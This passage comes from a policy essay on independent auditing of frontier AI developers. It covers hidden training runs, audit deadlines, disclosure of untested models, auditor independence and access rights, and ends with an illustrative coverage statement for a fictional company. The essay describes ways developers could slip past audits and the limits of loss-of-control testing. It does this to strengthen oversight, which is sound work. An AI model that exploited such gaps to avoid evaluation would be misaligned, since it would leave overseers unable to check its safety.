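Random selection cannot pick a model that the developer has left off the list. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing the list with records of how the developer used its computing power. If known projects account for 95% of the computing, any hidden training run must fit into the other 5%. At a very large developer, that could still be enough to train a powerful model. The method is also technically difficult, so auditors at the lower levels would mostly have to trust the developer's figures.

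### Should audits have fixed deadlines?

A deadline can make auditors stop before they have finished their work, as England's backstop dates did. Brundage warns that unrealistic deadlines could lead auditors to produce many low-quality audits. The White House dates carry some of this risk. Stan reports that the six companies aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by 31 January 2027, so an auditor hired on 31 December would have only a month to produce anything for it.

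A better rule would require auditors to publish what they have on a fixed date, with a list of unfinished work and a date for the next update. Readers would get timely information, and auditors would have less reason to present a rushed test as a complete one.

Developers could exploit such a rule by answering requests slowly until time ran out, so auditors should record how many days they waited for access. Brundage and colleagues go further, saying that auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without an adequate reason. This resembles the financial auditor's duty to reconsider the risk of fraud after a refusal. Their proposal needs a quick way to settle disputes, because some refusals will be justified.

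### Should auditors publish what they did not do?

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to list the risks or information it excludes and explain why. One reason they give as an example is a lack of resources, which the main public-audit standards do not include among their examples. The company's board and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report, while the public would get a summary of its scope, assurance level and conclusions. The summary should also include every exclusion, but it is less clear that it would under this proposal.

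The AI Evaluator Forum, an association whose founders include METR and SecureBio, has a standard that calls for evaluators to disclose limits on their access and on what they can publish. These disclosures can't show which developers had no audit, so a regulator would also need to publish a list of developers that marks those without one, much like South Africa's list of unfinished audits.

Auditors who disclose gaps might paste the same vague warnings into every report, and a company could advertise that it had passed an audit without mentioning the warnings. Even in financial auditing, many people wrongly believe that a clean opinion rules out fraud. Auditors can limit false reassurance by putting each gap beside the conclusion it weakens and by giving figures specific to each audit. They can identify secret models by letter, so that readers can count the models without learning the company's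 product plans.

### Where the comparison with public audit fails

There are few frontier developers, so it is easy to make a complete public list of them. But auditing one at random provides little information about the others, and auditors can't easily avoid depending on a few clients. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees may count as a threat to the firm's independence. A firm that only audited five AI developers, for equal fees, would get 20% of its fees from each.

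A developer may replace a model before its audit ends, whereas a ministry's accounts for a given year stay the same while auditors check them. METR's work at Anthropic took slightly longer than the gap between OpenAI's last two flagship models. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues propose automatically downgrading an audit's assurance after an important change to the system. Developers could also keep copies of retired models so that auditors could finish testing them. The results would still be useful if those models had helped to build their successors.

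AI auditors have few agreed standards, unlike financial auditors, who check accounts against detailed rules. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that there is little agreement about the main risks, and that it is notoriously hard to build tests that measure what they are meant to measure. If auditors check a company only against its own safety policy, a company with a vague policy will pass more easily than one with a strict policy.

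Most public auditors also have a legal right to records, while AI evaluators usually need the developer's consent. None of the designs above would have forced Anthropic to give AISI access to Mythos 5.1. Congress could require American companies to grant such access. In September, OpenAI backed a federal proposal to require independent safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Until such a law passes, publishing a developer's refusal may be the strongest penalty an evaluator can impose.

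### An illustrative coverage statement

The statement below is an illustration. It describes an imaginary audit of a fictional developer, Example AI, covering January to June 2027.

| Item | Entry on 31 July 2027 |
|---|---|
| Systems in the audit universe | Ten: three public models (A–C), one for selected customers (D) and six that only employees use (E–J) |
| Source of the list | Example AI supplied it. Known projects account for 95% of the company's computing |
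| Systems examined | A–D fully, E and F partly, G–J not at all |
| Coverage, counting full examinations only | 40% by number; 75% by computing used to run the models |
| Tests planned | 36: hacking, biology, loss of control and safeguards, for each model except J |
| Tests completed | 22 |
| Access refused | Models G and H, and one of four data centres |
| Conclusion | The auditors found no serious fault in A–D. They give no conclusion on the company as a whole, because they did not fully examine any of the six internal models |

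Example AI could truthfully advertise that the auditors completed 92% of the tests they began (22 of 24), even though they completed only 61% of the tests they had planned and 55% of the 40 they would have needed to cover every model.

Whoever writes the standards for AI audits would have to decide whether to allow a split conclusion like this one, which the rules on disclaimers forbid in financial audits. A split conclusion is more informative, but Example AI might quote only the favourable half.

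The second part of the statement explains each gap. The auditors planned 60 loss-of-control runs each for E and F but completed only 24. The failure rates come from the same 95% calculation as the earlier example of 30 clean runs.

| Gap | Cause | Effect on the conclusion | Completion date |
|---|---|---|---|
| G and H: all eight tests | Example AI refused access, citing trade secrets | No conclusion on either model. The auditors do not assume that they are as safe as the others | None agreed; the auditors will ask again on 1 September 2027 |
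| I: all four tests | Example AI replaced the model before testing began | No conclusion on the model or on the training data it wrote for C | 30 September 2027, using a stored copy |
| J: no tests planned | The auditors judged it low risk because it is a smaller version of A | Probably small, but nobody has checked | 31 December 2027, if the next random draw includes it |
| E and F: loss-of-control tests unfinished | One of the auditors' two specialists left | No failures seen, but the auditors can rule out only failure rates above 12%, instead of 5% as planned | 31 August 2027 |
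| One data centre not inspected | The building's owner refused entry | No conclusion on whether thieves could steal model weights there | 15 October 2027 |
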